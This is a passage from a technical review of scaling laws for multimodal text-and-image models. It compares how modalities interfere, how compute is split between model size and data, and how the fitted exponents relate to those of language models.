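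GenLIP was trained on the billion pairs eight times, for 8 billion samples in all. As part of a multimodal language model, it matched or beat SigLIP 2, a contrastive encoder trained on 40 billion samples, and was especially good at reading text in pictures. Better captions may account for only part of this fivefold reduction in samples, because GenLIP also has a different training objective, which resembles the language model's own. The encoders also differ in design and source data, so the comparison doesn't show how the rewritten captions would affect CLIP.

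Rewriting captions may also make a dataset less diverse, a drawback of synthetic captions that Liang and colleagues point out. This would matter most for the rare concepts, places and languages that benefit from more data.

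## Text and images in one model: help and interference

Most of the models described so far learn only from pictures and their captions. Many newer ones also learn from ordinary text, so that a single network can answer questions, describe pictures and draw them. The two kinds of data might help each other or compete for the same parameters. Two studies have examined this by fitting scaling laws to autoregressive models that represent pictures as codes from a fixed list. Both found that different kinds of data interfere with one another in small models and that the interference shrinks as models grow. Their results differ on whether it eventually turns into a benefit.

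### Seven kinds of data

For *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023), Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, or modalities: text, images, images with captions, speech, speech with transcripts, code, and molecules written as strings of symbols. They converted everything into tokens from one vocabulary of about 65,000, so that one transformer could learn any mixture. Each image became 1,024 codes from a list of 8,192, the same numbers as in DALL-E.

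For each modality, they trained models of seven sizes, from 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters, on 5, 10 and 100 billion tokens, and used no example twice. They then fitted the two-variable formula of Hoffmann and colleagues:

| Modality | Floor E | α (model size) | β (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.42 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Images | 2.84 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Images with captions | 2.47 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

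According to these fits, images benefit from scale more slowly than text does. But some of the published constants are probably wrong. With the published values of A and B, the formula gives a text model with 6.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens a loss of about 18 nats per token, while guessing uniformly among 65,000 tokens gives only 11.1. The constants in the two image rows give even higher losses, while those for speech and code give sensible ones. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe their text constants as similar to those of Hoffmann and colleagues, but Hoffmann's exponent for model size was nearly twice as large.

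### A law for two modalities

The team next trained models on seven pairs of modalities, with half the tokens from each. Three of the pairs included captioned images, combined with text, code or transcribed speech. They described the results with

L(N, D₁, D₂) = ½[L(N, D₁) + L(N, D₂)] − S + A/N^α + B/(D₁ + D₂)^β

The first term is the average loss of two models, each trained on one modality. S is the synergy, the most that the loss could fall because each modality contains information about the other. The last two terms represent competition between the modalities, which increases the loss. A/N^α comes from fitting both into one finite model, and B/(D₁ + D₂)^β comes from learning both with finite data. Each pair of modalities has its own constants.

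Suppose S is 0.10 nats and the two penalties are 0.09 and 0.05. The combined model is then 0.04 nats worse than the separate models. If more parameters and data reduce the penalties to 0.04 and 0.03, the combined model is 0.03 nats better. Aghajanyan and colleagues call the point where the penalties add up to S the competition barrier. This is a demanding standard because the two separate models together have twice as many parameters as the combined one.

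If S is positive, the formula guarantees that competition turns into synergy at some scale, because both competition terms shrink towards zero and S does not. Experiments can show where this happens within the range tested, but the fit alone cannot show that it will happen beyond that range. The formula also describes only the average loss, so it cannot show whether one modality improves while the other gets worse.

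### The test at 30 billion parameters

According to the fitted law for speech and text, the least compute needed to pass the barrier was about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, using a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. The team then trained models with 30 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. As predicted, the model trained on both modalities did better than the average of the models trained on speech alone and text alone.

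This was a real forecast, since the largest models in the fit had 6.7 billion parameters. However, it covered only one pair of modalities, which did not include images. The model was also trained on only 50 billion tokens, which is less than two per parameter, while a compute-optimal language model gets about 20. The result is therefore weak evidence that text and images would help each other in a model of 30 billion parameters trained in the usual way.

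Competition also showed up during training. In a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained on speech and text, the speech loss stayed flat for about 15,000 steps while the average loss fell smoothly. Such plateaus were rarer in larger models.

### Unequal mixtures and a new formula

Developers rarely use equal amounts of text and images. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) reports 268 training runs, of up to 150 billion tokens, with varying proportions of text, vision and audio. The models were mixtures of experts, a design that many leading multimodal systems use. Each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Here the router chose two of 16 experts, and one more expert processed every token. The six model sizes ranged from 457 million to 8.3 billion parameters, and the largest model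 used 2.6 billion for each token. N in the formula counts all the parameters.

The vision data were captioned images, half with the caption first and half with the image first, so the vision loss includes caption tokens as well as image tokens.

Khandelwal and colleagues fitted a separate loss for each modality, and made three changes to the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues.

**Shared capacity.** They replaced N with an effective number of parameters:

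N × e^(c(1 − h))

Here h is the share of training tokens from the modality whose loss is being predicted. If c is negative, other data use up some of the model's capacity.

**Transfer.** They multiplied the amount of data by e^(vk), where k is the other modality's share of the tokens. The other modality makes each token more useful when v is positive and interferes when v is negative. With two other modalities, the exponents add.

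**Repetition.** They replaced the number of tokens processed with U × φ(r), where U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of passes through them, and

φ(r) = 1 + R*(1 − e^(−(r − 1)/R*))

The first pass through the data counts in full, and each later pass counts for less. However many passes the model makes, a dataset is never worth more than 1 + R* times its size in fresh data.

With all three changes, the law for two modalities is

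L = E + A/[N e^(c(1 − h))]^α + B/[U φ(r) e^(vk)]^β

If a model trains on one modality without repetition, this becomes the original formula.

### How much text and vision interfere

| Loss on | Floor E | α | β | Shared capacity c | Transfer v from the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.91 | 0.34 | 0.34 | −0.46 | −0.56 |
| Vision | 5.67 | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.85 | −0.58 |

Vision has a much higher floor than text but approaches it faster. Ten times the parameters removes 68% of the size penalty for vision and 54% for text. All four interaction coefficients are negative, so text and vision interfere with each other. Their practical effect depends on the mixture:

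| Compared with training on one modality | 90% text, 10% vision | 50% text, 50% vision |
|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters for text | 96% | 80% |
| Effective parameters for vision | 47% | 66% |
| Value of a text token | 95% | 76% |
| Value of a vision token | 59% | 75% |

In a mixture with 90% text, the size penalty for vision rises by about half and its data penalty by about 30%, while both penalties for text rise by about 2%. This fits the team's observation that text loss hardly changed as they varied the share of vision between 5% and 25%.

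The evidence that some interference occurs is stronger than the evidence for how much of it comes from shared capacity and how much from transfer. With only two modalities, both effects depend on the other modality's share, so they are hard to tell apart. When the team removed the capacity term and refitted the law, its average error rose by 38%. Removing the transfer term left the average error about the same and raised the largest error from 2.2% to 2.6%.

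The exponents for vision are also uncertain. The study's main table gives α as 0.50, but its detailed results give 0.57. Fitting only the two smallest model sizes gave an α of 0.33, and adding the third raised it to 1.10.

In the largest model, the routers sent text and vision tokens to almost the same experts in the same proportions. The modalities therefore seem to compete because they share experts, not because each takes over some of them.

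### Understanding pictures and generating them

The coefficient of −0.58 combines two opposite effects. In a footnote, Khandelwal and colleagues fitted separate laws to the caption tokens that follow a picture, which measure image understanding, and to the image tokens that follow a caption, which measure image generation. The coefficient for transfer from text was +0.400 for understanding and −0.716 for generation. In a mixture that is half text, each vision token is worth 22% more for understanding and 30% less for generation than it would without the text.

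This split makes sense because a model that writes captions can use what it has learned about language elsewhere, whereas ordinary text contains little about the fine detail that accounts for most of the loss on a picture. But the positive coefficient doesn't guarantee a better model, because text still takes up some of the shared capacity. The study gives no uncertainty for these two numbers.

*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and Oxford, partly contradicts the result for generation. It held vision data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of text, and both understanding and generation improved steadily. Its models mostly generated images by flow matching instead of predicting codes, and they had separate feed-forward layers (which process each token on its own) for text and images. The study found that separating these layers reduces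 competition between the modalities, while sharing the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, helps training on each modality improve the other. These differences in design could explain why text helped generation in this study and hurt it in the other.

Learning from images slightly worsened text prediction in the Meta study too, but only when the images were complex. Compared with training on text alone, adding natural photographs increased text perplexity (e raised to the loss) by 0.075, while adding plain coloured backgrounds lowered it by 0.211. Training on images can also have benefits that don't show up in text loss. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) reports that multimodal training improved spatial reasoning on questions with no pictures.

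Learning to understand pictures helps a model generate them more than learning to generate helps it understand. In the Meta study, learning to generate pictures made little difference to understanding. *UniHetero* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2025) found that it helped understanding when the model predicted high-level features, such as objects and their locations, but often hurt when the model had to predict pixels.

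### Repeating images

Khandelwal and colleagues estimated R* at 1.00 for vision. A second pass through the data is then worth 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of a pass through fresh data, and a third is worth e^(−1) − e^(−2), or 23%. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) introduced this way of modeling repetition in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* and estimated R* at about 15 for text. Their models were dense, meaning they used all their parameters for every token.

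| Pass | Vision, R* = 1 | Text, R* = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 63% | 97% |
| Third | 23% | 91% |
| Fourth | 9% | 85% |
| Fifth | 3% | 79% |
| All five together | 1.98 fresh passes | 4.51 fresh passes |

The raw results support the low value for vision. Models trained for five passes over 5 billion unique vision tokens did no better than models trained for one pass over 15 billion, although they processed 67% more vision tokens.

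The two studies also used different kinds of model, so their results don't show that pictures are inherently less worth repeating than text. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that repeating text harms mixtures of experts sooner than dense models. In models that used 80 million parameters per token, the harm began at four passes for mixtures of experts and at about eight for dense models. After 32 passes, the dense models were better, although the mixtures of experts had been ahead on fresh data. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of their result, but they did not make a direct comparison by repeating text in their own models. CLIP models, which are dense and have a different objective, gain from many more passes.

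A single R* also doesn't account for model size. In the two smallest models, two passes through 5 billion vision tokens were almost as good as one pass through 10 billion, while larger models lost more from repetition. R* may therefore overestimate the value of repeated data for models much larger than 8 billion parameters.

Going beyond two passes can be worthwhile even when R* is low. Khandelwal and colleagues used their law to plan a model with 120 billion parameters and a budget of 15 trillion tokens, giving text, vision and audio equal importance. The best plan left more than a third of the available text unused and went through the trillion unique vision tokens 2.6 times, because another partial pass through the vision data would lower the average loss more than additional text would. This plan is far outside the range of the experiments, so it is better read as an illustration of the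 method than as a recommendation.

### Predictions for new runs

The team tested the law on three runs that it had not used for fitting. One was a larger model trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens. The other two started from a model already trained on 100 billion tokens of text and continued with 50 billion tokens of mixed data. The results for text and vision were:

| Run | Loss | Predicted | Measured | Error |
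|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion parameters, 92.5% text | Text | 2.487 | 2.426 | +2.5% |
| | Vision | 6.419 | 6.424 | −0.1% |
| Continued training, 80% text | Text | 2.563 | 2.590 | −1.0% |
| | Vision | 6.597 | 6.487 | +1.7% |
| Continued training, 20% text | Text | 2.597 | 2.784 | −6.7% |
| | Vision | 6.225 | 6.218 | +0.1% |

Eight of the nine predictions, including those for audio, were within 2.6% of the measured loss. The exception was text loss in the run that switched to mostly vision and audio. That loss jumped at the switch and did not fully recover. The law accounts for how many text tokens a model was trained on but not when, so it cannot predict this kind of forgetting.

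The percentage errors make the predictions look somewhat better than they are, because most of each loss is the floor. The 1.7% error in the second vision prediction is 0.11 nats, or 13% of the measured loss above the floor. The correlation of 0.999 between predicted and measured losses is even less informative. Text losses are near 2.6, audio losses near 5.2 and vision losses near 6.4, so predicting each modality's usual loss would also give a very high correlation.

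Khandelwal and colleagues warn that their coefficients could change with a different tokenizer, training objective, expert design or dataset. For example, their vision floor of 5.67 nats applies to codes from a list of about 131,000, so it cannot be compared with the 2.84 nats that Aghajanyan and colleagues reported for codes from a list of 8,192.

### What scale does to interference

For equal mixtures with weak interactions, the newer law reduces to nearly the same form as the older one: the average of two single-modality laws, plus competition penalties that shrink with model size and data. The important difference is S, which Khandelwal and colleagues left out because, with unlimited text and an unlimited model, adding pictures should not change the lowest possible loss on text. This argument is correct if the lowest possible loss is the entropy of the data. A permanent benefit from S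 would then mean that the single-modality laws had set that loss too high. Khandelwal and colleagues accept that a constant like S could belong in a law for the joint loss on paired data, because a caption contains information about its picture.

The two laws therefore make different predictions for very large models. If S is positive, a combined model eventually beats separate ones, whereas with the negative coefficients that Khandelwal and colleagues found, interference fades towards zero but never becomes a benefit. Their runs cannot show which prediction is right, because their largest model was smaller than the size at which Aghajanyan and colleagues saw speech and text cross the barrier.

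The share of training data that is paired may matter as well as scale. In *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, Ma and Narayanan (2026) point out that earlier laws treat synergy as a constant, and that earlier work never varied the share of paired examples while keeping the amount of each modality fixed. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a sentence about two photographs was true, a task that required both the sentence and the photographs. A typical run needed about 2,550 paired examples before it did better than chance, and adding unpaired photographs or sentences did not help. Unpaired questions did help on a different test, where the answer could often be inferred from the question alone. These were small classification experiments, so the same threshold is unlikely to apply to large generative models.

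## Splitting compute between model size and data

The usual advice for language models is to increase model size and training data at about the same rate as compute grows. There is no such agreement for single models trained on both text and images. Three studies of such models trained from scratch give values from 0.36 to 0.69 for a, the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. With ten times the compute, the best model would be 2.3 times as large and use 4.4 times the data at the lowest value, or be 4.9 times as large and use only about twice the data at the highest.

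Much of this spread arises because the studies measured different losses. Part of the rest probably comes from training settings that distort comparisons between small and large models.

### Models that read images but write only text

*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, April 2025) covers 457 models that take in text and images but produce only text. By default, 45% of the training data were captioned images, 45% were web documents that mix text and pictures, and 10% were plain text. The team fitted the two-variable formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the average loss on held-out text from all three kinds of data. For dense models of 0.3 to 4 billion parameters, this gave α = 0.301 and β = 0.335. The resulting exponents, a = 0.526 and b = 0.473, mean that model size and data should grow almost equally as compute increases. The value of a varied little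 with the kind of data, from 0.520 for captions to 0.532 for mixed documents.

They also fitted a power law with no constant term to the lowest loss at each compute budget C. The loss falls as C^−0.061 on captions, C^−0.046 on mixed documents, C^−0.042 on plain text and C^−0.049 on average. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the caption loss by 13% and the average loss by 11%.

The study compared early fusion, which feeds small image patches straight into the main transformer, with late fusion, which first processes the image with a separate encoder. When both designs were trained from scratch, their average loss fell at the same rate and reached about the same level. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, and its best models had fewer parameters for a given compute budget.

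Mixtures of experts, also called sparse models, gave a different split. Each had eight experts and used one per token. Counting only active parameters, those the model uses for a given token, Shukor and colleagues found a = 0.361 and b = 0.656, so data should grow much faster than active size. This follows from a much higher α, 0.710. Since a = β/(α + β), a size penalty that shrinks quickly leaves less reason to spend on size. (An appendix takes the high α as a sign that model size matters more, which contradicts both the formula and the main text.)

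These exponents are less certain than their three decimal places suggest. When the team refitted the law to 100 random resamples of its results, *a* had a mean of 0.543 and a standard deviation of 0.088, while *b* had a mean of 0.483 and a standard deviation of 0.058. The range within two standard deviations of the mean for *a* is 0.37 to 0.72, which covers nearly every value the other two studies report.

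### Models that also generate images

*Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, March 2026) studied models that produce both text and images. The models predict text token by token and generate images by flow matching on features from a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder instead of on pixels. The team, from Meta and New York University, used the IsoFLOP method to find the best split between model size and data separately for text loss and image loss.

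In dense models, text gave a = 0.47 and b = 0.53, and images gave a = 0.37 and b = 0.63. Tong and colleagues concluded that vision is much more "data-hungry" than language, and that the gap widens as models grow. Their argument starts from the two power laws, N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b. Solving the first for C and substituting it into the second gives

D ∝ N^(b/a)

The data requirement grows as N^1.70 for images (0.63/0.37) and N^1.13 for text (0.53/0.47), so the ratio of image to text data grows as N^0.57. If a model with 1 billion parameters needed equal amounts of both, one with 100 billion would need about 14 times as much image data as text, and one with 1 trillion would need 51 times as much. Developers would have to undertrain these larger models on images or overtrain them on text.

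The 14-fold figure is sensitive to small errors because it depends on a difference between two ratios. If both values of a were off by 0.02, the growth could be from about 5-fold to 43-fold. The comparison also holds model size fixed, so it gives the image side far more compute. With equal compute for both, the ratio of the data requirements grows only as C^0.10, or 26% for each tenfold increase in compute.

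Sparse models narrow the gap. When the model had 16 times as many experts as it used for each token, the exponents were a = 0.41 and b = 0.59 for text, and a = 0.36 and b = 0.64 for images. By the same derivation, the ratio grows as about N^0.34, where N is the number of active parameters. It therefore increases roughly 5-fold between 1 billion and 100 billion active parameters.

### Adding images without losing ground on text

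The third study, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, came from researchers at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong in July 2026. Its sparse models have 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, take images as raw patches, and output only text. Each was trained on 250 billion text tokens, plus up to 30% as many tokens from captioned images and documents that mix images and text, counting both patches and words.

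The exponents for plain text stayed near a = 0.65 and b = 0.35 in every mixture. For text in the image-text data, a fell from 0.686 to 0.622 as that data grew from 10% to 30% of the amount of text.

The study also asked how much extra compute a developer needs to add images without a higher loss on text. The team fitted the text loss of all the mixtures with one formula,

L = E + (K_r/C_text)^β

where C_text is the compute spent on text tokens and r is the amount of image-text data relative to text. The floor E and exponent β are the same for every mixture, and only K_r varies. Matching the loss of a text-only model then takes K_r/K₀ times as much text compute. The fitted ratios are 0.952, 0.915 and 0.899 for r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

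Suppose a text-only run uses 100 units of compute. Adding 30% as many image-text tokens to the same model and the same text raises the compute to 130 units. According to the fit, the developer needs only 0.899 × 130, or about 117 units, to match the text-only loss.

| Image-text tokens per 100 text tokens | Extra compute if all the text stays | Extra compute needed to match the text loss |
|---|---|---|
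| 10 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 20 | 20% | 9.8% |
| 30 | 30% | 16.9% |

The team calls this a budget-compensation rule. Images still use some of the budget, but less than the tokens they add. In the last row, 90 of the 117 units go to text and 27 to image-text data, so those 27 units replace 10 units of text.

The images are probably not the source of this saving. In a follow-up, *More Than Seeing*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether they received real images or blank padding of the same length. Within each pair, the loss on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13%. The words in the captions and documents are a likelier source. Another possibility is that a model trained on a mixture has made more updates by the time it has processed a given amount of text.

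The rule also assumes that the developer can choose a new model size, and that images change neither the floor nor the exponent of the text loss. A model whose size is already fixed may not reach the same loss.

### The exponents side by side

| Study | Models | Loss measured on | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Dense, early fusion | Text, average of three kinds of data | 0.526 | 0.473 |
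| | Dense, late fusion | Same | 0.636 | 0.462 |
| | Sparse, early fusion | Same | 0.361 | 0.656 |
| Tong and colleagues | Dense | Plain text | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| | Dense | Image features | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| | Sparse | Plain text | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| | Sparse | Image features | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Sparse | Plain text | about 0.65 | about 0.35 |
| | Sparse, r = 0.1 | Text in image-text data | 0.686 | 0.314 |
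| | Sparse, r = 0.3 | Text in image-text data | 0.622 | 0.378 |

Estimates of a differ between studies in two cases. For images, a is 0.36 or 0.37 in one study and above 0.6 in another. For plain text in sparse models, it is 0.41 in one study and 0.65 in another.

### Different losses

The disagreement about images is mostly one of wording. Tong and colleagues measured how well a model generates image features, while the July study measured how well a model predicts words that appear alongside images. A model could need much more data for the first task but not for the second.

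The second task also depends little on the images. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with padding, the loss on text in image-text data rose by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest. Most of the text loss therefore comes from ordinary language modeling, which would explain why its exponent is close to the one for plain text.

Even within image generation, the exponent depends on what the model predicts. Yan and colleagues found a = 0.55 for raw pixels at 32 by 32 resolution. Khandelwal and colleagues trained models to predict image codes, and their vision formula implies an even split of 0.50 and 0.50. The value of 0.37 comes from one method, flow matching on SigLIP 2 features, so it does not show that vision in general needs more data than language.

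### Image encoders, and whether their compute counts

*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the image encoder matters by comparing two versions of a sparse model at eleven sizes. One version used a pretrained SigLIP 2 encoder of about 400 million parameters, which continued to train with the rest of the model, and the other took in raw image patches. Both versions had the same training data and number of tokens per image.

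| Loss measured on | a, with encoder | a, without encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.422 | 0.427 |
| Text that follows images | 0.464 | 0.570 |

Removing the encoder raised a by about 0.11 for text that follows images, and the 80% intervals (0.458–0.472 with the encoder, 0.546–0.595 without) do not overlap. The increase is probably because the main transformer then has to learn to process images as well as language. The July study's models have no encoder, which may explain part of their high exponents for image-text data. It cannot explain their exponent of 0.65 for plain text, where removing the encoder made almost no difference.

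Shukor and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, with a higher a for models with an encoder (0.636 against 0.526). But they trained the encoder from scratch and scaled it with the rest of the model. They also left it out of model size but included it in compute, which is why the two late-fusion exponents add up to 1.10 instead of 1. The usual formula, applied to their fitted α and β, would give a = 0.54.

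Counting the encoder's compute can change the exponent more than using an encoder does. Chen and colleagues normally counted only the main transformer's compute, both in the total and as their measure of model size. When they added the encoder's compute to both, a for their encoder-based models fell from 0.464 to 0.273. A fixed-size encoder accounts for most of a small model's compute but not a large one's, so the combined compute per token grows more slowly than the main transformer's alone. An exponent for a model with an encoder therefore means little unless the paper states which compute it counts. The formula used by Tong and colleagues, C ≈ 6ND, has no separate term for their encoder.

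The equality of early and late fusion also depends on training both from scratch. At 10²¹ FLOPs, the largest budget Chen and colleagues fitted, models without a pretrained encoder needed about 1.6 times as much compute as models with one to reach the same loss on text that follows images. Their curves suggest that this gap would close at around 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or at a smaller budget if the compute used to run the encoder were included.

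### Counting tokens and parameters

The July study counts only the compute spent on the kind of data whose loss it is fitting, whereas Shukor and colleagues count the total compute. This difference cannot cause the disagreement, because each kind of data in a fixed mixture takes a constant fraction of the total. Counting one or the other therefore changes the constants in the power laws but not the exponents.

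The choice between active and total parameters can't explain why the three studies differ either, since all three count active parameters in sparse models. Switching to total parameters would barely change the exponents if the ratio between the two stays steady. The total is about 15 times the active count in Chen and colleagues' smallest model and 18 times in their largest, so using totals would change an exponent of 0.43 to about 0.45.

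The July study's parameter counts also leave out the layers that convert between tokens and vectors. The same omission was the biggest single error behind Kaplan and colleagues' high exponent. The July study's smallest model uses vectors of 640 numbers, so an output layer for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have 64 million parameters, almost as many as the 71 million the study counts. In the largest model, the same layer would add only about 7%, so the omission could inflate this study's exponents too.

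### Unfinished runs, long warmups and large batches

The studies also differ in how they handled the learning rate:

| Study | Learning rate after warmup | Loss used in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | Constant, then falls to zero over the final 20% of each run | Held-out data, end of run |
| Tong and colleagues | By default, falls along a cosine curve to 5% of its peak | Held-out data |
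| *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* | Constant | Training data, read during the run |

The July study's runs never reach the phase in which a falling learning rate lowers the loss. This may have affected its result, but Porian and colleagues found that careful learning-rate decay was not essential for recovering Hoffmann and colleagues' result in language models.

The warmup and batch size are more likely causes. In the July study, every model warmed up for 2,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each, or 16.8 billion tokens. A model with 3 billion active parameters uses about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs before it reaches its full learning rate. The follow-up used the same batch size and range of models, and its fits to image-text data correspond to total budgets of roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁹ to 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At the low end of that range, the largest model is either still warming up or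 missing from the comparison. If large models perform poorly in low-compute runs only because they are still warming up, the best size looks too small there and appears to grow too quickly as budgets rise.

Corrections as large as those Porian and colleagues obtained from the warmup and the optimiser settings would bring 0.65 down to about 0.5.

Chen and colleagues' models provide a rough check. They are also sparse, come from another Tencent team, cover a similar range of sizes and use the same number of warmup steps. But their batch size and learning rate vary with model size, and a for plain text is 0.42 to 0.43. The check is only rough because other details also differ, including the data and the number of experts. Nobody has yet retrained the July study's models with shorter warmups and smaller batches.

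The images themselves do not explain this, since Wu and colleagues found a = 0.649 for plain text with real images and 0.645 with padding instead. Their estimate depended more on the method of analysis, falling to 0.578 for both versions when they read the best model sizes off the lower edge of the training curves instead of fitting parabolas. For Chen and colleagues, estimates from the same two methods never differed by more than 0.013.

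### Conclusions that hold up

For dense models that take images as input and generate text, increasing model size and data at about the same rate is a reasonable default. The exponents of 0.526 and 0.47 come from different teams using different data and fitting methods, and the difference between them is well within the resampling error.

Sparse models probably need data to grow faster than active parameters. Both teams that compared sparse and dense models found this, and Chen and colleagues' text exponent is consistent with it. The size of the shift is uncertain because the exponent fell from 0.526 to 0.361 in one comparison but only from 0.47 to 0.41 (for text) in the other, and the models had different numbers of experts. The July study's exponent of 0.65 is the exception, but its training settings give good reason to doubt it.

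The evidence is weaker that a larger share of image data shifts the best split towards more data. The July study's drop from 0.686 to 0.622 is no bigger than the gap between the results of two ways of analysing the follow-up's runs. Shukor and colleagues saw a change in the same direction, with *a* between 0.518 and 0.527 in the two mixtures with the most captioned images and between 0.572 and 0.582 in the two with the fewest. That difference is also smaller than their resampling error.

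The choice of exponent matters less over a modest extrapolation than the table suggests. If two developers start from the same well-chosen small model and scale up compute a thousandfold, one using a = 0.65 and the other a = 0.47, their models will differ in size by a factor of 3.5. In the dense language models that Hoffmann and colleagues studied, missing the best model size by about that factor raises the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat.

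## How the measured rates compare with those of language models

GPT-3's exponent, the best known for language models, is 0.048, and many exponents for text-image models are two to four times as large. This might suggest that models learn about images faster than about text. The table lists some of the main results, and its last column shows how much the fitted quantity falls when compute increases tenfold.

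| Study | Quantity fitted | Floor | Exponent | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as listed by Henighan and colleagues | Total loss on text | None | 0.048 | −10% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, two fits | Reducible loss on text | 1.69–1.82 nats | 0.155–0.178 | −30% to −34% |
| Wu and colleagues | Reducible loss on plain text | 1.83 nats | 0.198 | −37% |
| Shukor and colleagues | Total loss on plain text | None | 0.042 | −9% |
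| Shukor and colleagues | Total loss on captions | None | 0.061 | −13% |
| Henighan and colleagues | Reducible loss, text-to-image | 1.93 nats | 0.15 | −29% |
| Henighan and colleagues | Reducible loss, uncaptioned 32 by 32 pictures | 2.21 nats | 0.10 | −21% |
| Cherti and colleagues | ImageNet error, CLIP trained on LAION | None | 0.11 | −22% |
| Cherti and colleagues | MS-COCO retrieval error, same models | None | 0.08 | −17% |
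| Nezhurina and colleagues | ImageNet error above the floor, CLIP | 11.1% | 0.227 | −41% |

The exponents for plain text alone range from 0.042 to 0.198, nearly the full range of the table, so the kind of data cannot be the main cause of the spread. The rows also measure three different quantities. GPT-3's 10% is a cut in the total loss, the 29% for text-to-image models is a cut in only the reducible loss, and the CLIP rows measure error rates. No general rule converts an error exponent into a loss exponent. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) found the two nearly equal for small classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. But in the image generator VAR, the exponent was 0.16 for the loss and 0.011 for the token error rate.

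Shukor and colleagues point out that their models' average loss falls with an exponent of 0.049, almost exactly GPT-3's. The two exponents can be compared because both describe the whole loss on text, without a floor. The match is partly luck, since the average combines 0.042 for plain text with 0.061 for captions.

### The effect of fitting a floor

A made-up example shows how much the fitted exponent depends on including a floor. Suppose five training runs, each with ten times the compute of the last, give the losses in the second column below. These losses come from the formula 2 + C^(−0.15), so a fit with a floor recovers an exponent of 0.15. The best straight-line fit on logarithmic axes, which has no floor, is 2.94 × C^(−0.031).

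| Compute | Loss | Fit with a floor | Fit without a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 2.74 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.55 |
| 1,000 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.21 |

The line without a floor is never off by more than about 2%, yet its exponent is only a fifth as large. The two exponents are related by

exponent without a floor ≈ exponent with a floor × (reducible loss / total loss)

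In the middle of the range, the reducible loss is 0.50 of 2.50 nats, or a fifth, so 0.15 becomes 0.03.

The same conversion reverses the comparison between GPT-3 and the 2020 text-to-image models. Only about 7% of the text-to-image models' loss was reducible at 1 petaflop-day, so their exponent of 0.15 with a floor corresponds to about 0.01 without one, compared with 0.048 for GPT-3. For reducible loss alone, the exponents are 0.15 for text-to-image and 0.155 to 0.198 for text, a small difference given how uncertain fitted floors are.

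### Text and images within one study

A fairer test compares losses that one team measured with one method. Three studies fitted the two-variable formula to each kind of data separately. If model size and data grow in the best proportion, the reducible loss in that formula falls with compute as

C^(−αβ/(α + β))

which gives these exponents:

| Study | Text | Images or captions |
|---|---|---|
| Shukor and colleagues | 0.161 | 0.162 (captions) |
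| Khandelwal and colleagues | 0.17 | 0.25 (images and their captions) |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.07 (images), 0.06 (images with captions) |

The first study found no difference between captions and plain text in how fast the reducible loss falls. When the fit leaves out the loss floor, the exponent is larger for captions (0.061) than for plain text (0.042). This is because captions have a lower fitted floor (1.57 nats, compared with 2.22), so a larger share of their loss can still shrink. These models never predict images, so the result only compares two kinds of text.

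The other two studies did measure the loss on images, but their results disagree. Khandelwal and colleagues' result is more credible, because the text and image constants that Aghajanyan and colleagues published imply impossibly high losses. But the size of the advantage for vision is uncertain. When Khandelwal and colleagues refitted their law to random subsets containing 90% of the runs, the exponent for model size averaged 0.54 for vision and 0.36 for text, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.05. The subsets share most of their runs, so these standard deviations understate the uncertainty. When the team left out the bigger models, the vision exponent swung widely and the fitted loss floor also changed, moving between 5.50 and 6.07 nats.

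Even if the higher exponent is right, it applies only to the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor. In the team's largest test run, this part was 0.52 of the 2.43 nats of text loss and 0.75 of the 6.42 nats of vision loss. At the fitted rates, ten times the compute would cut total text loss by about 7% and total vision loss by about 5%. So although vision loss approaches its floor faster in this study, its total falls by a slightly smaller percentage.

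### Whether the image tokenizer changes the rate

Khandelwal et al. and Aghajanyan et al. used different image tokenizers, but their studies also differ in architecture, training data and objective, so the tokenizer is only one possible cause of their disagreement.

Henighan and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they encoded one collection of web pictures in five ways:

| Encoding | Exponent for compute | Exponent for model size |
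|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, 8 by 8 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Raw pixels, 16 by 16 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
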